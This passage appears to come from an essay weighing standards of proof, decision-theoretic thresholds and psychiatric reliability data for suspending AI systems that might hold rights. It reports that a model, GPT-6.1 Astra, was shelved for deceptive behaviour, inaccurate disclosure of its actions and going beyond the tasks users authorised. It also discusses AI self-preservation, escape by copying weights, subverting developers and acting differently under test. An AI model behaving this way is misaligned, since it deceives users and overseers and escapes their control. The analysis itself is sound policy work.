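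The alternative is to make the AI's side prove that the AI is safe. Courts do not attach numbers to standards of proof, but rough numbers make the rules easier to compare.

| Who must prove what | The tribunal suspends the AI if it puts the chance of danger |
|---|---|
| Government proves danger beyond reasonable doubt | above about 95% |
| Government proves danger by clear and convincing evidence | above about 75% |
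| Government proves danger by a preponderance | above 50% |
| AI's side proves safety by a preponderance | at 50% or above |
| AI's side proves safety by clear and convincing evidence | at about 25% or above |
| AI's side proves safety beyond reasonable doubt | at about 5% or above |

Under the rules in the last two rows, the AI can stay off even when it is probably safe. People who say an AI should be off until proven safe usually mean a rule like one of these.

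American courts have allowed a limited shift of this kind in one national security case. Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, challenged his detention as an enemy combatant. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), four justices whose opinion controlled the result said he was entitled to know the basis for his detention and to contest it before a neutral decision-maker. But once the government had produced credible evidence, they said, the burden could move to him to rebut it with more persuasive evidence. An AI tribunal could likewise require the government to start with credible evidence, such as a documented attempt to escape monitoring, and then require the AI's agent to rebut it.

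#### Safety cases

Engineers in other fields have a more developed method for proving safety, called the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The builder must make the argument, and a regulator or reviewer looks for flaws in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most advanced AI models, arguing that their developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

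OpenAI adopted a version of this in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It admits that such a case is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

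The guidelines cover the developer's alignment training, containment and monitoring of the model. Bu reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news article, that a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk independently, and that the training team must reply. The safety case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

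These rules explicitly shift the burden of proof to the team that wants to train the model. A single unconvinced reviewer can stop the training, and silence counts as a reason to stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the rules apply only to training by reinforcement, not to the model's later use. But in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the principle by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

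OpenAI's leaders go further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want every company to prove it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross a set capability threshold. They leave open how to enforce this and what role governments would have.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

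OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, is a clear recent example of a developer holding back a model because it was not satisfied with it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

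Jain also described a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was more capable and had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but also more likely to push through one it should have respected.

A government that had to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence might well have lost on this record. The published findings compare GPT-6.1 Astra with an earlier model that OpenAI continued to offer, and they do not include any injury that Astra had caused. Under a rule that the developer must show safety, the same findings were plainly enough. The example therefore supports both camps, because admirers can say that the company caught a problem before anyone was hurt, and critics can say that nobody ever had to establish how dangerous the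 model was.

It matters that the decision concerned a product. OpenAI lost some revenue, but no person lost their liberty. According to reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company also hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and build later versions from it. For a rights-bearing AI, that would be forced retraining, which arguably calls for far more proof than holding back a release.

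Governments have started to ask for the same reversal. Mowshowitz also describes a motion in which Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Uthmeier cited OpenAI's own statements that it does not fully understand its product and that the technology may threaten human survival. Such admissions could be a good reason to make a developer prove safety, but using them as evidence against it also gives other developers a good reason to keep quiet about their own uncertainty.

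### Denying AI any right that could obstruct a shutdown

Some people would give AI no rights, so that no shutdown would need a hearing. One of them is Bengio, and Alexander and Simon would use his design for a non-agentic AI as their monitor. The title of one widely shared article gives his view that people demanding rights for AI "are making a huge mistake". He has also warned that AI already shows signs of self-preservation and that humans should be ready to shut it down.

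Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, wrote in a 2025 essay, "We must build AI for people; not to be a person", and followed it in September 2026 with *A warning about 'model welfare'*. The title of an account of a January 2026 Davos panel with Tegmark and Harari describes granting robots rights and then building superintelligence as "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history". The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's campaign group, organised a *Pro-Human AI Declaration* that Alexander and Simon present as a call for a ban on AI personhood. The institute's Mark Brakel wrote *Should AIs be people too?* in June 2026, and Alexander and Simon count him among those who expect rights to make AI harder to govern.

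The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects for a different reason in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*. She thinks it is impossible to build an artefact that is a peer to a human. She argues that if the law gave responsibility to anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly, that thing would become "just a vector of power for capital". On this view the danger comes from the owners, because a firm could create a million legal persons overnight and use their rights, including the right not to be shut down, for its own ends.

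A hearing answers the worry about off-switches better than it answers Bryson's objection. Alexander and Simon reply to that worry that the law already restricts the liberty of persons with rights. Their reply works if a government can meet the standard of proof. If the standard is so high that a tribunal can hardly ever order a suspension, Bengio is right in practice. But even a very low standard would not meet Bryson's objection, because a company could still hide behind the rights of systems it had mass-produced. Strict criteria for personhood might prevent that.

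Several American states have already passed laws against AI personhood. *Denying Personhood to AI* (2026), a working paper by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, analyses this legislation. Alexander also co-wrote the proposal for an off-switch. Idaho's legislature provided in 2022 that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and "environmental elements" shall not be granted personhood. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather. The lists suggest that legislators were thinking about lawsuits on behalf of rivers at least as much as about misaligned AI.

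Statutes like these make it unlikely that an AI will obtain rights in a state court, but they do less for safety than their supporters may hope. They protect the owner's power to shut a system down but do not require the owner to use it. A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI over its developer's objection still faces the developer's own property and due process rights, and a court would usually hold the government to the ordinary civil standard of proof. State legislatures also cannot decide who counts as a person under the federal Constitution, though federal courts have shown no sign of including machines.

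Alexander and Simon also object that, in the longer term, the law tends to produce conflict when it refuses to recognise someone whom many people consider a person. They cite the treatment of nomadic peoples. The comparison assumes that future AIs will be enough like persons for many people to take their side, and if they are not, the statutes do no harm.

### Abuse and the difficulty of proving a negative

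A rule that lets the government act on little or no proof is also easier to misuse. Alexander and Simon's history of due process gives a precedent. English commoners had won jury trials and access to lawyers by the 1400s, but these protections did not extend to supposed enemies of the state. From 1487 to 1641, the authorities could use that label in place of evidence to bring almost anyone before the Star Chamber, a court notorious for secret trials and torture.

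"Misaligned" could become that kind of label. A careless definition would cover an AI that refused an official's illegal order or reported its developer's fraud. If its agent then had to prove it safe, the official or the developer could keep it silent for as long as the dispute lasted. Salib and Goldstein's work suggests that a developer might also have a commercial reason to silence an obsolete model, which it could do by declining to pay for a safety case.

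The main trouble with putting the burden on the developer is that its interests may differ from the AI's. In ordinary industries, the company that must prove safety also bears the loss if it can't, so an aircraft manufacturer will spend heavily to get its aircraft approved. A rights-bearing AI would depend on a company that has the strongest motive to defend its newest, most profitable and perhaps most dangerous systems. The AI's own agent should therefore be able to make the case for its safety, with access to the weights, the training records and enough computing power to run tests. The government might have to pay for this.

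Outside reviewers would help if they are independent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. One of them had co-led its safety case programme. They argue that colleagues have become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This is their side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. It is still relevant to any scheme in which staff must write dissents against a safety case, because a dissent is worth little if its writer expects to be fired.

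Proving that an AI is safe is difficult because it means proving a negative. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has six people and four months for the work, and it will publish the questions it could not answer.

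Most of these claims are negative, and some are harder to prove than others. An assessor could in principle search the complete records of internal use and report that they contain no attempt. But however many tests fail to elicit subversion, they can't completely rule out that another test would, or that a capable system might behave well because it recognises a test. If the AI's side had to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt, a harmless AI could therefore remain off forever, through no fault of its own or its agent's.

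Engineers avoid this by proving something narrower. A safety case claims only that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, such as a sealed research environment without internet access, and much of the argument depends on that context. The method works well for a tool but less well for a person, whose liberty consists largely in being able to go where nobody has planned. The AI's agent might easily show that the AI is safe in a sealed environment but never be able to show that it is safe at large. Altman and Brockman's proposal raises a harder version of the problem. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. On that view, an AI could prove that its goals are good without proving that it is safe.

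Shifting the burden of proof over time might resolve part of the conflict. The law could require a developer to prove safety before an AI first runs outside a laboratory, when holding it back resembles the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The criteria for personhood would include moral alignment, so the AI's side would have to supply convincing evidence of it again when the system applied for recognition. After that, the government would have to prove that something had changed or that the original evidence was wrong. Human beings never have to pass such an examination, and an AI that was already a person before the state recognised it might fairly object to it. But the AI would face the examination only once, with its developer's records available and before anyone had accused it of anything.

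## What each kind of error costs and what threshold follows

People often disagree about the standard of proof because they disagree about how bad it is to suspend a harmless AI or to leave a dangerous one running. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan used decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate a threshold of proof from how bad each mistake is judged to be. He wrote about trials, but the same arithmetic works for a suspension hearing.

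### Kaplan's rule

Let p be the probability that the AI is dangerous, as the tribunal sees it. Let C be the cost of a wrongful suspension and L the cost of a wrongful release. Suspending is a mistake only if the AI is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Leaving the AI running is a mistake only if the AI is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × L. The tribunal should suspend when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

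Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by C + L gives

p > C / (C + L)

Ligertwood derives an equivalent of Kaplan's formula in *The Uncertainty of Proof*. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The table applies this rule to AI.

| Cost of the mistakes | Suspend above | Among 100 AIs exactly at the threshold |
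|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50 dangerous, 50 harmless |
| Wrongful suspension 3 times as costly | 75% | 75 dangerous, 25 harmless |
| Wrongful suspension 9 times as costly | 90% | 90 dangerous, 10 harmless |
| Wrongful release 99 times as costly | 1% | 1 dangerous, 99 harmless |

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so high stakes do not by themselves justify a high standard. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, an economic analysis of standards of proof, observes that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and that increasing both harms by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. He criticises *Addington*, among other cases, on this ground. Burger did compare the two errors, and thought that a mistake could hurt the patient much more than the state. If clear and convincing evidence means about 75 per cent, his standard implies that a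 wrongful commitment is about three times as bad as a wrongful release.

Each cost is the difference in value between a mistake and the correct decision in the same case. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, illustrates this with a juror who rates the four possible outcomes of a trial from 0 to 1. Convicting the guilty scores 1, acquitting the innocent 2/3, acquitting the guilty 1/2 and convicting the innocent 0. A wrongful conviction therefore costs 2/3 and a wrongful acquittal costs 1/2, which puts the threshold for conviction at 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

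Suspension harms an AI even when it is correct, and counting that harm raises the threshold. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther 2026) assigns no loss to a correct conviction, on the ground that the guilty deserve their punishment. A misaligned AI may not deserve suspension, since it did not choose its training. Suppose suspension harms any AI by 10 units and a dangerous AI would do 40 units of harm if left running. Suspending a safe AI then causes a loss of 10. Leaving a dangerous AI running causes a net loss of 30, because the AI avoids the 10 units of harm from suspension. Suspension is therefore justified when the probability that the AI is dangerous exceeds 25 per cent. If we ignored the dangerous AI's own loss, the threshold would be 20 per cent. The gap between the two thresholds becomes negligible when the feared harm is very large.

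### Reversible suspension and catastrophic harm

If a suspended AI experiences nothing and can later resume where it stopped, as Alexander and Simon hold, a short wrongful suspension does it little harm. Failing to suspend a dangerous AI might lead to many deaths. A ratio of 99 to 1 between these harms is then a modest estimate, and it puts the threshold for suspension at a 1 per cent probability of danger or lower.

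L is an average, so this does not assume that every dangerous AI would cause a disaster. Suppose one dangerous system in 1,000 would do harm 100,000 times as bad as a wrongful suspension, and the others would do none. L is still about 100 times C, so the threshold is again about 1 per cent.

Kaplow accepts this kind of reasoning for laws that regulate future conduct, which he says include civil commitment. In his example, a driving examiner should be much surer of an applicant who wants to transport hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver. He compares these laws to medicine, where doctors reserve risky treatments for patients who almost certainly need them but may give a cheap, safe one to people who probably don't. On Alexander and Simon's account, a brief pause is close to the cheap, safe treatment.

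On these assumptions, all three American standards, including preponderance of the evidence, are therefore far too demanding. A defender of clear and convincing evidence has to show either that the harms from the two kinds of error are less unequal than they look or that something besides those harms should set the threshold.

### Whether the costs are really so lopsided

A threshold of 1 per cent would stop a great many harmless AIs. Suppose a monitor finds 10,000 systems that each have a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. The authority could suspend them all, although about 9,900 are harmless. The calculation already accounts for this result, absurd as it sounds, because 9,900 wrongful suspensions do as much harm as 100 wrongful releases that are each 99 times as bad.

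The objection works only if wrongful suspensions do more harm together than separately, which they probably do. A hospital could replace one suspended system but perhaps not all its systems in the same week, and harmless AIs that saw thousands of others suspended might stop cooperating. Even if these effects tripled C, the threshold would rise only to about 3 per cent.

Milder measures can make a bigger difference to the threshold. The lecture notes on Kaplan's article in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13* list as an objection to his approach that a court cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the likelihood of guilt. A board can do something similar with an AI by cutting off its network access or limiting it to certain tasks. L then covers only the harm that suspension would prevent but the restriction would not.

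If the restriction reduced L from 99 times C to a third of C, the threshold would rise from 1 to 75 per cent. To do that, it would have to remove about 99 per cent of the expected harm. It would have to remove even more if the restriction itself harmed the AI substantially, because suspension would then add less to the AI's loss. Such a large reduction is plausible for a system that can hurt people only through the internet, but less so for one that might escape the restriction. The case for a high standard is therefore much stronger when the law requires the authority to try milder measures first.

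#### When a suspension becomes permanent

A permanent suspension amounts to deletion, so it raises C. Suppose, generously to the AI, that it is as bad as killing a human being. Suspending a dangerous AI causes that loss too, so the net harm of wrongly releasing one is the number of people it would kill minus one. The threshold is then 50 per cent if a dangerous AI would kill two people on average, 75 per cent if it would kill one and a third, and 1 per cent if it would kill 100. If the average is one death or less, no amount of proof would justify the suspension.

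Permanence therefore justifies requiring much more proof when an AI might kill one person, but not when it might kill thousands. Alexander and Simon come close to the first conclusion. They think that if a court had to weigh actual deletion against equally grave harm to humans, the law might not clearly favour deletion, especially if the harm was only predicted.

A board that considers only the six months each renewal adds could renew a suspension forever without counting the loss of the AI's whole future. The board should include in C the chance that the AI will never run again. But a longer suspension also prevents harm for longer, so it calls for a higher threshold only if C grows faster than L.

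### Enormous harms with tiny probabilities

Anyone can make the threshold as small as they like by raising L. If an official claims that an AI could end civilisation and sets L at a million times C, the threshold falls to about one in a million. Nobody can be that sure that a capable AI is safe, so the authority could suspend any capable AI and never restart it.

Ligertwood describes a similar problem in criminal law, where a man is on trial for a burglary during a wave of burglaries. If he committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm, and convicting him wrongly might seem to do little harm because he has a criminal record, no job and no family to support. A jury that followed Kaplan's formula could convict him on slight evidence, but the law has never allowed this. An unpopular AI with no customers to speak for it would be in much the same position.

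There are several replies, and they work best against the most extreme claims. Running the AI might prevent a disaster, for instance by finding a treatment for a new disease or helping to stop a hostile AI. If speculative disasters count in L, speculative rescues should count in C, and the rule then gives no clear answer. Suspending one AI prevents little if a rival's system would cause the same disaster anyway. A legislature could also tell the tribunal to ignore any harm unless there is evidence of how this particular system might cause it.

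These replies do not help an AI that engineers have caught copying its weights to an outside server, if they think there is a 5 per cent chance that it meant to escape and do serious harm. The engineers have evidence about a specific route to harm, and if wrongful release is 99 times as bad as wrongful suspension, the rule still favours suspending the AI.

### Whether rights should limit the calculation

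Many people think rights exist partly to stop the state from trading one person's liberty for benefits to others. On that view, adding up the harms of errors is the wrong way to choose a standard of proof. In Tribe's version of this argument, the presumption of innocence, the right to a lawyer and similar rules matter both because they change verdicts and because they affirm respect for the accused as a human being.

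Günther derives a numerical threshold from a similar idea. He assumes that a criminal judge has only two aims, to give people what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment, so deterrence and incapacitation do not count. Every wrong verdict is unjust, but a wrongful conviction also punishes someone who does not deserve it, so it is always worse than a wrongful acquittal. If it is s times as bad, the threshold for conviction is s/(s + 1), which is always above one half. He suggests s = 10 for a thirty-year sentence for murder, which gives a threshold of about 91 per cent.

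Preventive suspension is not punishment, and its whole purpose is the incapacitation that Günther excludes. If his argument did apply here, it would rule out suspending an AI that is probably harmless. Yet states quarantine people who have been near an infection even though most of them may be healthy. A floor of 50 per cent therefore fits a trial for past harm much better than a preventive review.

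Humans also have rights at stake. Alexander and Simon point out that international law protects the right to life and forbids states to allow genocide, and that a state may sometimes be responsible for failing to protect people from private killers. If so, a court has to weigh the rights of humans against those of the AI, and the number of people at risk seems relevant.

Rights could still restrict which losses count. A tribunal might count deaths and serious injuries in L but ignore a developer's lost revenue, or officials' embarrassment at something the AI published. Excluding those losses would raise the threshold for many ordinary disputes and leave it low for catastrophes.

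#### Official abuse

Kaplow, who generally weighs costs and benefits, accepts that official abuse can justify a very high threshold. A government can concentrate its resources on a political opponent and may even fabricate evidence. If convictions are too easy, the harm extends beyond the defendant to everyone who stays silent out of fear. He thinks this risk may help explain the criminal standard, and he notes that similar abuse can arise in any case the government brings.

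The same could happen to an AI that had reported an official's fraud. But Kaplow also points out that cases of abuse are hard to identify in advance, and that applying a very strict standard to all cases can itself cause problems. If an authority needed near-certain proof to suspend an AI, it would be less dangerous to whistleblowers but much less able to stop a system that really was trying to escape. Independent reviewers and warning signs published in advance would probably prevent more abuse with less loss of safety. They would not help if the government controlled the monitor that produced the evidence. A high standard might not help much then either, since a government that can invent weak evidence can often invent strong evidence.

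### When the AI may not be a person

So far C has rested on the assumption that the AI has interests like a person's. Lawmakers might recognise an AI as a person while doubting this. Schwitzgebel's *Debatable AI Persons* considers five ways to treat such a system. The last column of the table adds what each would probably mean for suspension.

| Option | What the AI would receive | Probable rule for suspension |
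|---|---|---|
| No rights | Nothing, because it is property | The owner decides |
| Full rights | Equality with humans | The same proof as for a human |
| Animal-like rights | Protection from cruelty and from deletion without good reason | A good reason, with little formal proof |
| Credence-weighted rights | Rights in proportion to the probability that it is a person | A threshold that falls with that probability |
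| Patchy rights | Full rights in some areas and none in others | Wider grounds than for a human, but an official process |

His main example is an AI that has a 15 per cent chance of being a person. With full rights, rescuers would have to save two such systems before one human, although both are probably ordinary machines. With rights weighted by that probability, rescuers would save one human before six such systems, but would save seven before the human. Each AI might also have 15 per cent of a vote.

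The same weighting changes the threshold for suspension. Suppose that wrongly suspending an AI known to be a person is three times as bad as wrongly releasing it, so the threshold is 75 per cent. If the AI has only a 20 per cent chance of being a person, the expected loss from wrongful suspension is a fifth as large, and C falls from 3 × L to 0.6 × L. The threshold is then 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 per cent. If the chance were one third, the threshold would be 50 per cent, the preponderance standard.

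The discount applies only to the AI's own loss, since the customers who depend on the system are certainly people. If their loss made up a third of the original C, C falls only to 1.4 × L and the threshold is about 58 per cent.

Schwitzgebel thinks weighting fails whether or not the AIs are persons. If they are, they are seriously oppressed, since they get much less than they deserve. If they are not, humans still make real sacrifices for them, and the partial protections still hinder safety measures such as shutdown and testing. Nobody could justify the percentages precisely or expect wide agreement on them. Some rights also don't work when divided. If someone who cheated an AI paid only 15 per cent of the normal penalty, the cheating might remain profitable.

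A tribunal that applied the discount would also reopen the question of the AI's status in every case. A legislature could reasonably take the doubt into account once, when it sets the standard for a whole class of systems. This would resemble patchy rights, which Schwitzgebel thinks might be the best of the five if such systems exist, though he would prefer that nobody create such systems unless truly necessary.

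### Tribe's objections to the calculation

Tribe thought Kaplan's model was too simple to guide the law. His first objection is that the cost of a mistake depends on how the court came to make it. A lynching is worse than a wrongful conviction after a fair trial, and convicting an innocent person may be worse when guilt seemed barely more likely than not than when it seemed almost certain. C therefore changes with the probability, and there may be no single correct threshold.

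For AI, this could raise the threshold considerably. Suspending a system on a 1 per cent suspicion would lead other AIs to conclude that their liberty counts for little. If L is 99, and C is 1 when the evidence is strong but 20 when it is weak, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, still well below preponderance.

Tribe's second objection is that jurors may hope the defendant is guilty, because it is distressing to think that an innocent person has been tried while the real criminal is free. That hope may influence how they read the evidence and, if they also choose the threshold, how much evidence they demand. A board frightened by a recent accident could likewise misread the evidence against an AI or demand too little of it. He concludes that lawmakers should decide in advance how bad each kind of mistake is, and the tribunal should only find the facts. This seems right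 for AI, and lawmakers could still set different thresholds for systems with different capabilities.

He also objects that the model omits facts that lawmakers need, such as how many innocent people come to trial and how easily they can appear guilty. He considers a better method, in which lawmakers estimate how many innocent people would be convicted for each share of the guilty convicted, then choose the combination they prefer. They might choose to convict 80 per cent of the guilty and 1.2 per cent of the innocent. But he thinks a community that had openly made this choice would find it hard to keep saying that it never sacrifices innocent people for social gain. He also expects lawmakers to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to count.

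With AI, the harm of a catastrophe is the largest number in the calculation and one of the hardest to estimate. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the threshold for suspension is 10 per cent, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. Reasonable experts could easily disagree by that much. The formula is still useful for checking whether someone's standard fits their other beliefs, but a tribunal that announced a threshold of 0.7 per cent would be claiming more precision than anyone has.

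Günther replies that some of Kaplan's critics, including Tribe, assume correct convictions and correct acquittals can differ in value, while on his own account of justice they cannot. This reply does not address Tribe's point that people also care about how a court reaches its verdict.

### How the standard changes behaviour

Kaplow's main criticism is that a standard of proof affects people who never appear before the tribunal. He argues that courts punish past acts to influence what people do beforehand. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because innocent people fear a mistaken verdict. The best standard therefore has almost nothing to do with whether this defendant is more likely guilty than not.

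For rules about future conduct, such as licensing, Kaplow thinks the probability in the case at hand does matter, along with harms and benefits, and his result is close to Kaplan's. But many decisions both control future conduct and deter others. Taking away a drunk driver's licence, for example, keeps that driver off the road and discourages other people from driving drunk. In these mixed cases he would add up all the effects before choosing a standard.

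Suspending an AI is probably a mixed case. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 per cent leads an authority to suspend two more dangerous AIs and ten more harmless ones. If a wrongful release does 100 units of harm and a wrongful suspension does 10, the change prevents 200 units of harm and causes 100, so it looks worthwhile. But if 1,000 other harmless AIs stop doing useful but unusual work for fear of looking suspicious, and 0.2 units of value are lost for each, that adds another 200 units of harm, and the lower threshold does more harm than good. It might still be worthwhile if it also made developers more careful, so that they built fewer dangerous systems.

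The authority would adapt too. Kaplow notes that when proof becomes harder, enforcers may pursue fewer cases and work harder on each one. For AI, this could mean more thorough testing before a hearing, which would help harmless systems and expose some dangerous ones. But he warns that stricter proof can, in plausible settings, increase the number of false convictions. Wrongful suspensions could likewise increase if a high standard encouraged companies to run many more AIs, each with a small chance of being wrongly suspended.

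No rights-bearing AIs exist, so nobody has measured these effects in them. The effects are a reason to doubt a threshold as low as 1 per cent for long suspensions, which AIs and developers would fear most. They matter much less for a pause of a few days, unless the authority uses such pauses so often that AIs begin to plan around them.

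## How often psychiatric diagnosis and commitment go wrong

Kaplan's formula gives a threshold, but a tribunal must still estimate how likely the person before it is to be dangerous. In commitment cases that estimate comes mostly from psychiatrists, and Burger doubted in *Addington* that they could ever be certain about illness and danger. Researchers have since measured how often clinicians agree on a diagnosis and how often predictions of violence come true. A 2025 study also followed patients whom some physicians would have hospitalised and others would have released.

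### Measuring agreement between clinicians

The usual test of a diagnosis is to have two clinicians assess the same patients separately and count how often they agree, but the raw count can mislead. If two clinicians each diagnosed a rare disorder in 2 patients out of 100, chosen at random, they would still agree about 96 per cent of the time, because they would both say no to nearly everyone.

A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

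kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses schizophrenia in 20 of them. Both diagnose it in the same 12 patients, and each diagnoses it in 8 others. They both rule it out for the remaining 72, so they agree about 84 patients. If each had assigned 20 diagnoses at random, they would have agreed about roughly 68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Although the psychiatrists agree about 84 per cent of the patients, when one diagnoses schizophrenia, the other does so only 12 times in 20.

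### The DSM-5 field trials

The American Psychiatric Association tested many of the diagnoses in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada before publishing it. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Trials for the previous edition had relied on selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured research interviews. The new trials took patients as they came, including those with several disorders or unclear symptoms, but deliberately included more with rare conditions.

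The trials produced reasonably precise estimates for 23 diagnoses. The table gives some of those for adults.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites combined | Range between sites | The trials' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75–0.80 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63–0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27–0.73 | Good |
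| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39–0.50 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | One site | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13–0.42 | Questionable |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 0.21 | One site | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | About 0 | −0.04–0.19 | Unacceptable |

The labels are generous by older standards. Researchers in the 1970s called a kappa satisfactory only if it was above 0.7, according to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026). Only one of the 23 diagnoses, major neurocognitive disorder, would have met that threshold.

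Addington was diagnosed with schizophrenia. At the Toronto site, clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia in about 37 per cent of the clinic's patients, and kappa was 0.50. Those figures imply that when one clinician made the diagnosis, a second agreed about two times in three. In San Antonio the diagnosis was rarer, at 13 per cent, and kappa was 0.39, so the second clinician agreed slightly less than half the time.

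A court should not read this as the rate of wrongful commitment, partly because the Texas jury had to decide whether Addington was mentally ill, not which illness he had. If one psychiatrist diagnoses schizophrenia and another bipolar disorder, they still agree that the patient is seriously ill. Regier and colleagues trace some of their low scores to this kind of disagreement. One clinician may find that a patient meets the criteria for four disorders, including depression, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. This lowers kappa for depression even though both clinicians think the patient is ill.

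Each clinician also had only one interview. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the trials, estimates that about two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit. Texas doctors usually knew far more about a patient by the time the state sought an indefinite commitment. Structured interviews also improve reliability. A meta-analysis cited in *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* found kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 with one widely used interview schedule.

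However, two clinicians can agree on a diagnosis and both be wrong. Kappa doesn't measure how often this happens, and psychiatry has few laboratory tests that could show whether a diagnosis is correct.

### Doctors who read the same case

Some of the disagreement in the field trials may have arisen because patients told the two clinicians different things. In 2025, Boberg and colleagues removed that source of variation by giving written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis from a list of 30.

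Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55 per cent of the time, and chance alone would have produced agreement 13 per cent of the time. That gives a score of 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle many raters. Experience made no significant difference, and qualified psychiatrists did only slightly better than trainees.

The doctors chose the diagnosis that the researchers had intended 66 per cent of the time, but the rate varied widely by disorder. They recognised bipolar disorder in 94 per cent of answers and obsessive-compulsive disorder in 92 per cent, but schizophrenia in only 37, 43 and 54 per cent across its three cases. In the first of these cases, more doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder than schizophrenia. They seem to have focused on a conspicuous symptom and given too little weight to signs of psychosis.

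Boberg and colleagues suggest that agreement in ordinary practice is probably lower still, since their doctors all had the same complete information. That seems plausible but not certain, because a doctor who can question a patient may clear up the point on which readers of a written case disagree. The intended diagnoses were the consensus of a few experts, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

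All nine written cases described people who were ill, and the field trials recruited patients from psychiatric clinics, so neither study shows how often a psychiatrist would find illness in a healthy person who was merely odd. The risk of that error was Burger's main reason for rejecting the preponderance standard. The typical mistake in the written cases was to choose a milder condition than the intended one, and such testimony would probably make a court less inclined to commit.

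### Predicting violence

Danger is harder to establish than illness. Clinicians now often assess it with structured tools that score a patient on factors such as past violence and substance use. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 such tools. The studies followed 10,460 people after discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals in twelve wealthy countries.

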